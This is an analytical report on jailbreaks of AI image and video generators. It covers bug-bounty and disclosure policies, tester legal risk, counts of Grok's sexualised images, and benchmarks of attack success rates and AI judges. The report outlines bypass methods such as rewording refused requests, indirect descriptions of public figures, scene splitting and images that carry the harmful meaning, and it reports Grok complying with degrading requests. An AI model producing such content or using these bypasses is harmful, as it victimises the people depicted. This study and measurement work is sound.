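A jailbreak works when a filter fails to detect a prohibited request that the model can still act on. If the developer blocks the reported prompt, it will fail when the finder retries it, as an exploit would after a software patch, but other prompts with the same effect may still work. Blocking a whole family of prompts requires retraining a filter or the model, which may then refuse legitimate requests that resemble them. Improving the output filter is closer to a real patch because that filter checks the finished video, regardless of the prompt.

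Mindgard, the British testing company behind the Grok bypass, told OpenAI on 28 January 2026 that people could manipulate ChatGPT into making sexualised images of real people, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI later said it had fixed what appears to be the same flaw, but the researchers told the BBC they had found another method that worked, according to Nairametrics. The same thing happened with the violent-image prompt in June. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) calls this pattern a "cat-and-mouse game".

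Jailbreaks are also harder to confirm. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explains that a language model's output varies with context and chance, which makes reports hard to reproduce or validate. A developer checking a report can face the same uncertainty Axios faced with the Grok bypass.

Software flaws don't always get a clean patch either. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports such flaws, told OpenAI about one in its coding tool Codex. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty, and said the flaw wasn't in the default version of the product. The Zero Day Initiative (2026) made the flaw public 63 days after reporting it, and its only advice to users was to restrict their use of the product.

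### What OpenAI, Google and xAI will pay for

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its original bug bounty, explaining on a 2024 version of the programme's page that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed people to a separate form.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty programme, specifically for safety. It accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account restrictions. It still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may pay case by case for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix (OpenAI, 2026). The second condition is hard for a content-filter bypass to meet, for the reasons above. A way around an identity check like Sora's would be more likely to qualify, since the company could repair or replace the check.

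The agent category also requires a hijack to work at least half the time. That makes some sense when the attacker may get only one chance at a victim. The same threshold for video filters would exclude a bypass that worked once in ten attempts, even though someone making prohibited clips could keep trying.

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in its private biology programme. In July 2026 it doubled the reward there to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the programme's whole set of biosafety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers that guard its models. These programmes weaken the argument that jailbreaks can't fit a bounty, because a company can set a fixed challenge, define success in advance and pay only for methods that succeed. A video company could do the same for likeness protection,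 with volunteers who let testers try to impersonate them.

OpenAI has meanwhile raised its bounties. Pogorelec reported in November that exceptional critical findings could now earn $172,000 (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

Google took a similar position on jailbreaks when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products, but doesn't pay for these reports. It reserves the top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products.

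Google can attract testers when it pays them, but a feedback button is unlikely to draw the same effort. At an invitation-only event on AI flaws in Tokyo in April 2025, participants filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, published a contact file for Grok that directed jailbreak reports to a safety email address and security flaws to a paid programme with rewards from $250 to $20,000. The file's expiry date was 7 June 2026, five days before Mindgard sent its Grok report to the safety address. For security flaws, the file ruled out reports whose only proof was a video, a test that most launch-week jailbreak claims would fail.

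Most other AI companies are no more welcoming. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that only 16% specified which AI problems they would accept. Another 44% didn't mention AI in their policies, and 39% dismissed AI reports or had no way to receive them. Jailbreaks were among the problems companies most often excluded.

### When to publish, and how much

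The case for immediate publication is stronger for a hosted video service than for most software. Software users need time to install a patch, but a video company can change its filters for everyone at once. People whose likeness could be misused can also act on a warning, for instance by withdrawing permission to use it. The main argument against immediate publication is that anyone can use a published prompt until the developer blocks it.

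Coordinated disclosure gives the developer time to fix a flaw, but people disagree about who should set the publication date. The security firm modzero describes one view, that the developer should choose it because publishing before a fix exposes users needlessly. Modzero's researchers followed that approach for over a decade and were disappointed, because many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

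Disclosure policies usually set a fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm Trail of Bits publishes after 90 days if the developer has neither fixed the flaw nor proposed another timetable. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually complex. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software, similarly allows it to publish when a developer hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

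CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports among companies, has tried this process with jailbreaks. In March 2025 it notified most of the affected companies about two methods that worked on several chatbots, giving them time before it published on 25 April. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that companies had changed their services to prevent the attacks, but it gives readers little evidence about the fixes. Of the seven companies in its list of responses, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, and it called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture.

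Delays can also last so long that a report mostly concerns an old product. 0DIN (2026) published a record on Grok 2 and Grok 3 nearly a year after receiving it, when its list of eligible models had already moved on to Grok 4 and 4.2. The cases discussed here vary widely:

| Publisher | System | Reported | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | ChatGPT, sexualised images | 28 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 22 days |
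| Mindgard | Grok, images | 12 June 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 32 days |
| CERT/CC | Several chatbots | 6 March 2025 for most | 25 April 2025 | 50 days |
| Zero Day Initiative | Codex, software flaw | 24 February 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 63 days |
| 0DIN | Sora | 13 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 201 days |
| 0DIN | Grok 2 and Grok 3 | 21 July 2025 | 10 July 2026 | 354 days |

Withholding the working details allows an early public warning but leaves outsiders unable to check the claim. It can also create a private market for those details. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to its customers, who can use the details to test and defend their own systems. Independent researchers who don't pay must wait, and even then they don't get the full prompts.

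A jailbreak report can be informative without the prompt if it gives the service, version and date, the number of attempts, and the result of a retest after the fix. The public Sora record outlines the finder's approach but omits the version, the number of attempts and any retest.

### Legal risks for testers

Testing safeguards can put the tester at legal risk even when the developer would welcome the result. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told Axios that further work on the Grok jailbreak would probably turn up "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". Bounty rules offer limited protection. Under the terms in xAI's contact file, participants took part at their own risk and could recover no more than $200 from the company.

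In 2024 a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for the testing. The promise about accounts matters a great deal for video, because careful testing produces many blocked requests, and companies such as Runway suspend accounts for those. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy is weaker than a law. It was also written for research on security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a generator will make prohibited videos.

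No company can give permission to create child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing it is a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, and both countries' laws can cover realistic AI-generated images. Outside testers therefore risk prosecution if they measure how often a generator fulfills requests for it, so the lack of public jailbreak reports about this material is not evidence that the filters work.

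In November 2025 the UK government announced a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate child abuse images. The proposal covered only approved organisations, so it would not protect independent researchers or hobbyists who ran the same tests.

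## Outside tests and counts of harmful videos

Launch-week claims and bounty reports mostly describe single successes. Journalists and campaign groups have tried to measure rates, in two ways. In a prompt test, they send a generator a list of requests and record how many succeed. In a count, they collect videos that users have already made and work out what share is harmful.

A prompt test divides successes by the number of requests on the tester's list, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the list. A count divides harmful items by all the finished items in the sample. It misses refused requests because they produce nothing to collect.

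Suppose users send one service 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 prohibited ones, and its filters stop 900 of the prohibited ones. Another service has no filters, and its users send 9,000 harmless requests and only 100 prohibited ones. Each service produces 100 harmful videos among 9,100, so a count would give both the same rate of 1.1%. A prompt test would tell them apart, but it wouldn't show that the service with filters receives ten times as many prohibited requests.

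### Sora 2 and false news footage

In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested whether Sora 2 would make fake news footage. Two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from the company's database and asked Sora for a video of each (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). They skipped six claims about named public officials because OpenAI had said that Sora would decline to depict public figures. When Sora refused a request, they reworded it up to twice.

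Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 false claims, or 80%. Eleven came from the first request and five from a reworded one. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers. Most looked like news bulletins, with an anchor reading the false claim.

The 80% is the share of claims for which at least one request worked. If the analysts used both rewordings before giving up on a claim, they sent between 33 and 38 requests, of which 42% to 48% worked. The success rate on first requests was 55%. All these figures come from the same afternoon of testing, and with only 20 claims, chance could have changed the 80% substantially. Sixteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

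The first requests stated the false claim plainly. Eleven of the successes came from these requests, which suggests that the service had no filter, or one that didn't cover false news, rather than that it was jailbroken. The five reworded requests are closer to jailbreaks because the service had refused an earlier version, but the rewording took no special skill.

It's debatable how much of this OpenAI meant to block. A spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. That rule concerns how somebody uses a video, which the generator can't detect. To refuse only the false stories, a filter would need information about what had really happened in the previous three weeks. Rubinson and Chomnalez didn't test true stories or obvious fiction, so they didn't measure how often the generator refuses acceptable requests.

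The four refusals are hard to explain too. Two of the refused claims were about medicine, one was about an attack on a synagogue, and one was that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters. Yet Sora had evidently produced a very similar scene before, because NewsGuard had already found three Sora videos, with millions of views in total, that people were sharing as proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. OpenAI may have tightened the filter by the time of the test, or the filter may react to small details of a request.

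One experiment, not counted in the 80%, used a disguised request. Sora refused requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October it accepted an indirect description and made videos of a man who looked like him. This was a jailbreak of the input filter, but it apparently stopped working within days. The analysts tried again from several accounts on 15 and 16 October and failed. Similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

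### How the list of requests shapes the result

Other testers at about the same time found Sora 2 comparatively strict. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, sent 50 hateful text requests to Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 1 and Sora 2, and Hedra's Character-3. The generators produced videos at least 40% of the time, and Sora 2 performed best, according to *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* (ADL, 2025). That figure includes every request that yielded a video, and some of those videos may not have been hateful.

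The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* reports that Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora was highly restricted.

These results are compatible with NewsGuard's. The Tow Center requested only videos of public figures, while NewsGuard excluded claims centred on public officials, so Sora's protection for famous faces largely determined the Tow Center's result but hardly affected NewsGuard's. None of these tests can grade a service's safeguards as a whole, because its filters for likeness, hate and false news may differ greatly in strength.

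Testing the same services again can at least show a direction of change. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, examined AI systems' willingness to make fake election images in August 2026 and again in October. It found that OpenAI had "significantly improved its protections", while Google's Gemini and Meta AI had made convincing fakes easier to create. Pearl (2026), who quotes these findings in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, then tried a request on two of the services and got nearly the opposite result. Gemini refused, while ChatGPT at first drew a cartoon, as OpenAI had said it would, but its safeguard failed on a follow-up request. The safeguard had held both times when a CNET reporter tried something similar.

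A single attempt on each service is too little to overturn the Brennan Center's findings. All of these election tests used still images. Jiang and colleagues tested video models, including Seedance 2.0, but in a laboratory benchmark with different requests.

### Three counts of Grok's images

The largest counts concern Grok, from Musk's company xAI, and they also cover still images. Grok has an account on the social network X, and in late 2025 anyone could reply to another person's photo there and ask Grok to alter it. The account would then post the result publicly. Users began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

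Because the account posted in public, outsiders could collect its images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed a collection made on 2 January for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published a much larger analysis in *The New York Times*, titled *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The estimate of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

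| Source of the count | Images examined | Category counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 chosen at random, from 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million of 4.6 million |

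All three used AI models to sort the pictures. Bouchaud used one of Google's and checked 100 images by hand. The *Times* used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. According to Red Hot Cyber, the model had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of relevant images the model found. People then checked every image that appeared to show a child.

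A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated a total of 3,002,712. With a sample that large, chance would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children and estimated 23,338 in all. This estimate is less precise because it rests on far fewer images, and chance alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible.

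CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters much more than its sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH included photorealistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. That definition would include Musk's picture of himself. CCDH didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't distinguish altered photos of real women from pictures of people who don't exist. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without someone's consent must be lower.

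How much lower is unclear. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, estimated in December that Grok was producing roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The surge in use explains only part of the gap. In the nine days before Musk's post, Grok published 311,762 images, or about 24 a minute. If half of those showed people in minimal clothing, as in Bouchaud's sample, that is about 12 a minute, still well above Copyleaks' estimate. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each group counted as nonconsensual or sexualised.

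Over the nine days from 31 December, Grok's output rose to more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the earlier number. The share that was sexualised doesn't seem to have changed nearly as much, although the three definitions differ. The millions of sexualised images therefore mostly reflect the increase in use, and there is little sign that a filter suddenly failed.

Most of this did not involve jailbreaking. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that users made "simple and straightforward" requests and did not need to bypass any safeguards. xAI had also allowed adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025, through a setting called "Spicy Mode". A bug-bounty researcher looking for clever bypasses could have missed the problem.

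### What happened after xAI promised restrictions

On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. The standalone app still let people generate images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that on 14 January the company said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and that these also applied to paying users.

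AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A filter is the most likely cause, but the paywall had also changed who could make images. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If they tended to ask for minimal clothing less often than other users, the share would have fallen somewhat even without a better filter. Conger and colleagues found that, under the new rule, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

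The promise covered the Grok account on X. Nine Reuters reporters tested whether the chatbot itself would make nonconsensual images, using clothed photos of themselves and one another rather than of strangers. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January and 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

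The reporters did not disguise these requests. In 31 of the 45 successful cases, they warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said that the images would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so the task was probably not beyond current filters.

Grok's compliance fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but with so few requests, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. xAI didn't tell Reuters whether it had altered the system between rounds. When Grok produced no suitable image, it often gave a generic error, no response or a picture of somebody else. It called the request inappropriate in only seven replies, so some of the apparent refusals may have been technical failures.

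The reporters avoided asking for full nudity or explicit sex acts. AI Forensics found much more explicit images and videos on Grok's own website, where the overwhelming majority of the content in 2,000 user conversations showed nudity or sexual activity. The group's brief doesn't include an explanation of how it selected those conversations or a separate count of videos, so we can't calculate a rate for Grok's video generator. The finding does establish that explicit video was part of the problem and that the restrictions on X didn't address it.

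In June 2026, *Wired* reported that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the material the journalists found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The files could date from before January, so the report is stronger evidence of poor removal than of a weak filter. Removal was already slow in January. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and some images could still be opened at their direct URLs after the posts containing them were gone.

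The image bypass that Mindgard reported drew attention back to the filters in July. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

### Open-weight video models

The operator of a hosted service like Grok can at least change its filters. *Video Deepfake Abuse*, published by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues in December 2025, examines models that people can download and run themselves. The researchers chose ten popular families of open-weight video models and searched for each name in ordinary and explicit sections of Reddit, on the AI model-sharing website CivitAI, and in an archive of CivitAI's content.

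Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 15.79% of the search results in the ordinary Reddit sections and 40.08% in the explicit ones. On CivitAI and the archive, it made up 41.20% of model listings for ordinary content and 61.96% of those for explicit content. It also made up 94.08% of CivitAI's explicit videos, but this largely reflects its general popularity there, since it made up 90.62% of the ordinary videos too.

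These percentages are shares of what the searches returned for the ten chosen models. They don't measure what proportion of Wan's videos are explicit or how much abuse comes from open-weight models compared with hosted services. The researchers also had to use all explicit content as a stand-in for nonconsensual content, although much of it may show consenting or invented adults.

They made one comparison with a hosted model, xAI's Grok Imagine, whose developer allows explicit video. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the explicit Reddit discussion they sampled, but relative to its share of ordinary discussion, it came up much less often in explicit sections than Wan did. They collected these data in November, just before the surge in Grok's image editing, and later added a note that a closed model can also be severely misused when its controls are weak.

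Alibaba says it filtered inappropriate material from Wan's training data, but gives almost no details. Even a model trained on little explicit material can learn to produce it through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples. CivitAI reported that its users trained 446,000 small add-ons this way in 2024, for all purposes. Developers therefore need to test what their models can do after fine-tuning, but none of the ten developers mentioned doing so. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one brief reply.

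Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering training data can still help a great deal. Their main example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer removed adult content from the data before training version 2. On CivitAI, they found 37,075 explicit models based on version 1 and only 186 based on version 2, a 199-fold difference.

Version 2's general unpopularity may explain most of that difference. The researchers also report that there were 0.49 explicit models for every ordinary one with version 1, and 0.20 with version 2. These figures imply that version 2 had about 80 times fewer ordinary models as well. The filtering seems to have reduced explicit use relative to other uses by a factor of about two and a half, but it's harder to credit it with the whole 199-fold gap. The filtering and the unpopularity are also connected, since some users said they had abandoned version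 2 because it couldn't make explicit images. They could keep using version 1, which was already on their computers.

The clearest trend in abusive video comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British organisation that finds and removes child abuse material. It reported a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues quote. The rise began from a very small base. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 8,029 realistic images and videos together, so the 2024 figure for videos can't have been much above 30. The counts also depend on what people report and how hard analysts search, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. According to CBS News, IWF's analysts believe more offenders are using the tools as they improve. The counts don't show how much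 of the material came from hosted services.

### Whether filters reduce harm or move it

When one service tightens its filters, its users may give up or move to a less strict service. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement. Grok users didn't need to change companies, because the app and website still accepted requests that the Grok account on X refused. Outsiders could no longer see most of what people made in those two places, so the fall on X can't be used to estimate how many people switched.

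Making the images in private instead would still have changed the harm. In Bouchaud's data, 95.3% of the mentions of Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. A woman could find the altered picture directly beneath her own photo, where her friends and followers would see it too. An image made in the app doesn't reach her or them unless somebody shares it. But the website produced far more explicit material, which can do more damage if it becomes public.

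The January surge is evidence that displacement is incomplete. Tools for making fake nudes had existed for years, but Grok's output rose 14-fold in nine days once image editing was free, highly publicised and available in a reply. Many of those users had presumably not been making such pictures elsewhere. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't equivalent, because those were sexual videos and many of Grok's images showed swimwear. But if convenience attracted new users, removing it should deter some of them.

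Kamachee and colleagues make a similar case against what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are pointless once an unsafe model is available. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the files. They add that many people who make nonconsensual deepfakes are teenagers, who may be easier to deter by making the process slightly harder.

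One weakness of the comparison is that someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal version of a sexual deepfake made without consent, so a person who wants one may search harder. Committed users also organise, as they did after CivitAI banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses in May 2025, partly under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media described the ban as a major blow to the people making this material. Members of the community then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another platform, Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

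The displacement in that episode was real, but it took a coordinated effort by people who already knew how to use the models. Casual users are less likely to follow, and stronger filters on hosted services probably reduce the total harm, though by less than the drop on any one service would suggest. No one has measured the difference for Grok. That would require counts from several services before and after a restriction, and a way to estimate private use.

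Apps could narrow the gap between casual and committed users. Developers build "nudify" apps on open-weight models, and these apps let people with no technical knowledge make a fake in minutes. App stores can make such tools harder to find, but Apple and Google have been inconsistent. Engadget reported in January 2026 that both still offered Grok, although they had removed similar apps from other developers.

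## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defences

The outside tests described so far used short lists of requests and little repetition. Researchers in universities and companies run larger experiments, most of which follow the same plan. They choose a fixed set of prohibited requests, send it to several models, allow a set number of attempts per request, and have people or another AI model judge the results. They then calculate an attack success rate, usually per request rather than per attempt. Changing any of these steps can move the rate by tens of percentage points even when the safeguards stay the same.

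### The first broad benchmark for video

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad set of requests for harmful videos for testing text-to-video models. It covers 14 categories of harm, including gore, copyright, misinformation and sequences that are harmful even though each frame is harmless on its own. Of its 5,151 requests, 2,841 came from existing collections of prompts and unsafe images, GPT-4 wrote 1,558, and known jailbreak methods produced the other 752. The researchers ran only 689 of them because of computing costs and blocked requests, generating one video per request with each of nine models.

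No model did best on every aspect. Human reviewers found no pornography in the videos from Stable Video Diffusion but judged 70% of its videos unsafe when the request concerned illegal activities. Runway's Gen-3 also produced no pornography but failed on every request for a public figure. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each aspect gets. Miao and colleagues weighted all 14 equally. Their percentages imply about 85 requests for pornography and only 21 for copyright, so one copyright request counted about four times as much as one for pornography.

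Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest average rate, 18.9% according to the human reviewers, although it had no filter for sexual content. Its rate was low largely because it was a poor generator. Many of its public figures were unrecognisable, and it often missed the implied meaning of suggestive requests. Miao and colleagues predicted that the risks would grow as models improved. If they were right, a generator's attack success rate can rise between versions even if its filters get no worse.

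Ma and colleagues tried to separate safety from ability in SafeGen-Bench, the benchmark that pairs harmless text with a harmless opening picture. They scored each video for unsafety and for quality, meaning how well it followed the request. Of the five models, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average on both, 17.1 for unsafety and 46.9 for quality, while the open model CogVideoX had the highest, 44.5 and 66.8. These averages can't be read as success rates. Gen-3 Turbo's filters rejected some requests, which accounts for part of its low unsafety score, but the model also struggled with an ordinary request for a woman dancing on a road.

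The same problem affects tests of attacks. Ma and colleagues applied two existing methods of disguising a request to three open models. For requests about self-harm, a text filter stopped 35% of the originals but only 9% and 13% of the disguised versions. Yet CogVideoX's unsafety score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 with one method and 40.5 with the other. Its quality score fell too, apparently because it could not interpret the disguised requests. Open-Sora-Plan's unsafety score hardly changed, so against that model the disguise got more requests past the filter without making the output much less unsafe. An attack that looks useless against a weak generator may therefore start working when the company releases a better one.

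### How the number of attempts changes the rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined how studies of language models calculate jailbreak success rates. One earlier study had compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open chatbot model, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the researchers had generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but for the other they had generated only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between 89% and 31% is weak evidence of which method is better.

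Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating 160 plain requests without a jailbreak. With 50 attempts each, on a setting that makes the model's answers vary more, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests, a single attempt succeeded for 31% of them, and the best of 17 specialised jailbreak methods reached 88% in about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of that method's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

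How much an attacker gains by repeating requests depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose two video services each fail on 20% of first attempts. One always lets through the same 20 requests out of 100 and blocks the other 80, so after 50 attempts at each request, still only 20% have succeeded. The other has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, so after 50 attempts almost every request has succeeded at least once. A study that reports only first attempts would show the same failure rate for both services, although a persistent user could defeat the second far more easily.

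Few studies allow hundreds of attempts at generating a video, which takes much longer than generating text. *RISE* (2026), which covers still-image generators such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, allows three attempts per prompt.

### What counts as a harmful request or video

The choice of requests can matter as much as the number of attempts, so a company could truthfully quote different success rates for the same generator. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial video generators on two sets of unsafe requests. The 700 plainly worded requests from T2VSafetyBench succeeded 51% to 91% of the time, depending on the generator, while the 50 requests from SafeWatch succeeded 20% to 48% of the time.

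Some requests in these sets aren't prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests they had repeated, which another team had written to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. An answer to a permitted question still counts as a successful attack in the study.

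The definition of a harmful video can be just as loose. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, asked 403 people to label videos from an open generator and classed 937 as unsafe. The largest category, "Distorted/Weird", applied to 590 of these, though a video could belong to more than one category. A company probably has no rule against weird videos, so a detector trained on these labels is partly learning to catch videos that a commercial filter doesn't need to block.

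### Automated judges

Watching thousands of harmful videos is slow and unpleasant, so most researchers use an AI model as the judge. The judge makes two kinds of error, and both enter the measured rate:

measured rate = (share of harmful videos it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless videos it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each of two systems' outputs are harmful, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of the harmful outputs and 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system.

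In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o and human volunteers disagreed about how many videos were unsafe. GPT-4o judged one frame per second, while at least three volunteers watched each video in full. For copyright requests sent to Kling, GPT-4o classed 85.7% of the videos as violations and the volunteers only 38.1%. For disturbing content from Vidu, another Chinese generator, GPT-4o's rate was 22.2% and the volunteers' was 48.9%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so Kling's overall rates were close, at 30.0% and 27.2%. The safety rankings still differed, with Luma third safest according to GPT-4o and fifth according to the volunteers.

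Miao and colleagues considered GPT-4o good enough for large tests because its scores correlated with the volunteers' at more than 0.75 in most aspects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The weakest correlation, 0.627, was for harm that emerges when elements of a video are linked over time. In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a newer judge agreed well with three human experts about the harmfulness of the text and pictures that users submitted, but correlated with them at only 0.546 on the finished videos. Automated judges seem to be least reliable at assessing the kinds of harm that are specific to video.

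Having people label a sample of outputs helps check an automated judge. Zou and colleagues did this with three labellers for three generators. In their main test, the human rates were within about 1.5 percentage points of the automated ones, both with and without their defence. This makes it unlikely that a biased judge produced the large improvement they measured, though agreement on an average can hide errors that cancel out, as they did with Kling.

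### Attacks on commercial generators

Researchers have published several attacks on commercial video generators. Many of these attacks exploit filters that check words, pictures or individual scenes separately. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* reports average success rates of 68.6% on Sora 2, 77.2% on Luma Ray2, 78.2% on Veo 2, 78.6% on the first version of Kling and 84.1% on Hailuo. Sun and colleagues put the harmful meaning in uploaded images and kept the text vague. Their attacks succeeded 74.8% of the time on Veo 3.1 and every time on Wan 2.7.

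Such figures can't reliably be compared across studies. Sora 2 had the lowest rate of the five systems in the scene-splitting study, but the highest of the six that Zou and colleagues tested, at 90.7%. (Their text attributes that figure to Kling, but their tables show that it belongs to Sora 2.) The 90.7% came from plainly worded requests, so ranking the two results would suggest that simply asking Sora 2 for prohibited content works better than a specialised attack.

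Zou and colleagues also ran the scene-splitting attack and measured a 93.3% success rate on Sora 2, almost 25 points above the original study. Both studies drew on T2VSafetyBench, but the original used 11 of its 14 aspects and Zou and colleagues used all of them. The model or its filters may have changed between the tests, and the judges or the number of attempts may have differed. In Zou and colleagues' own experiment, the attack raised the success rate by less than three points over plain requests, because the safeguards blocked few of the plain requests.

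Their results are also hard to reconcile with the outside tests. They found that Sora 2 failed on 92% of requests involving public figures, but the Tow Center had found it highly restricted in showing famous people at a protest. OpenAI may have applied different rules in the app and the API, or the two sets of requests may have named people differently.

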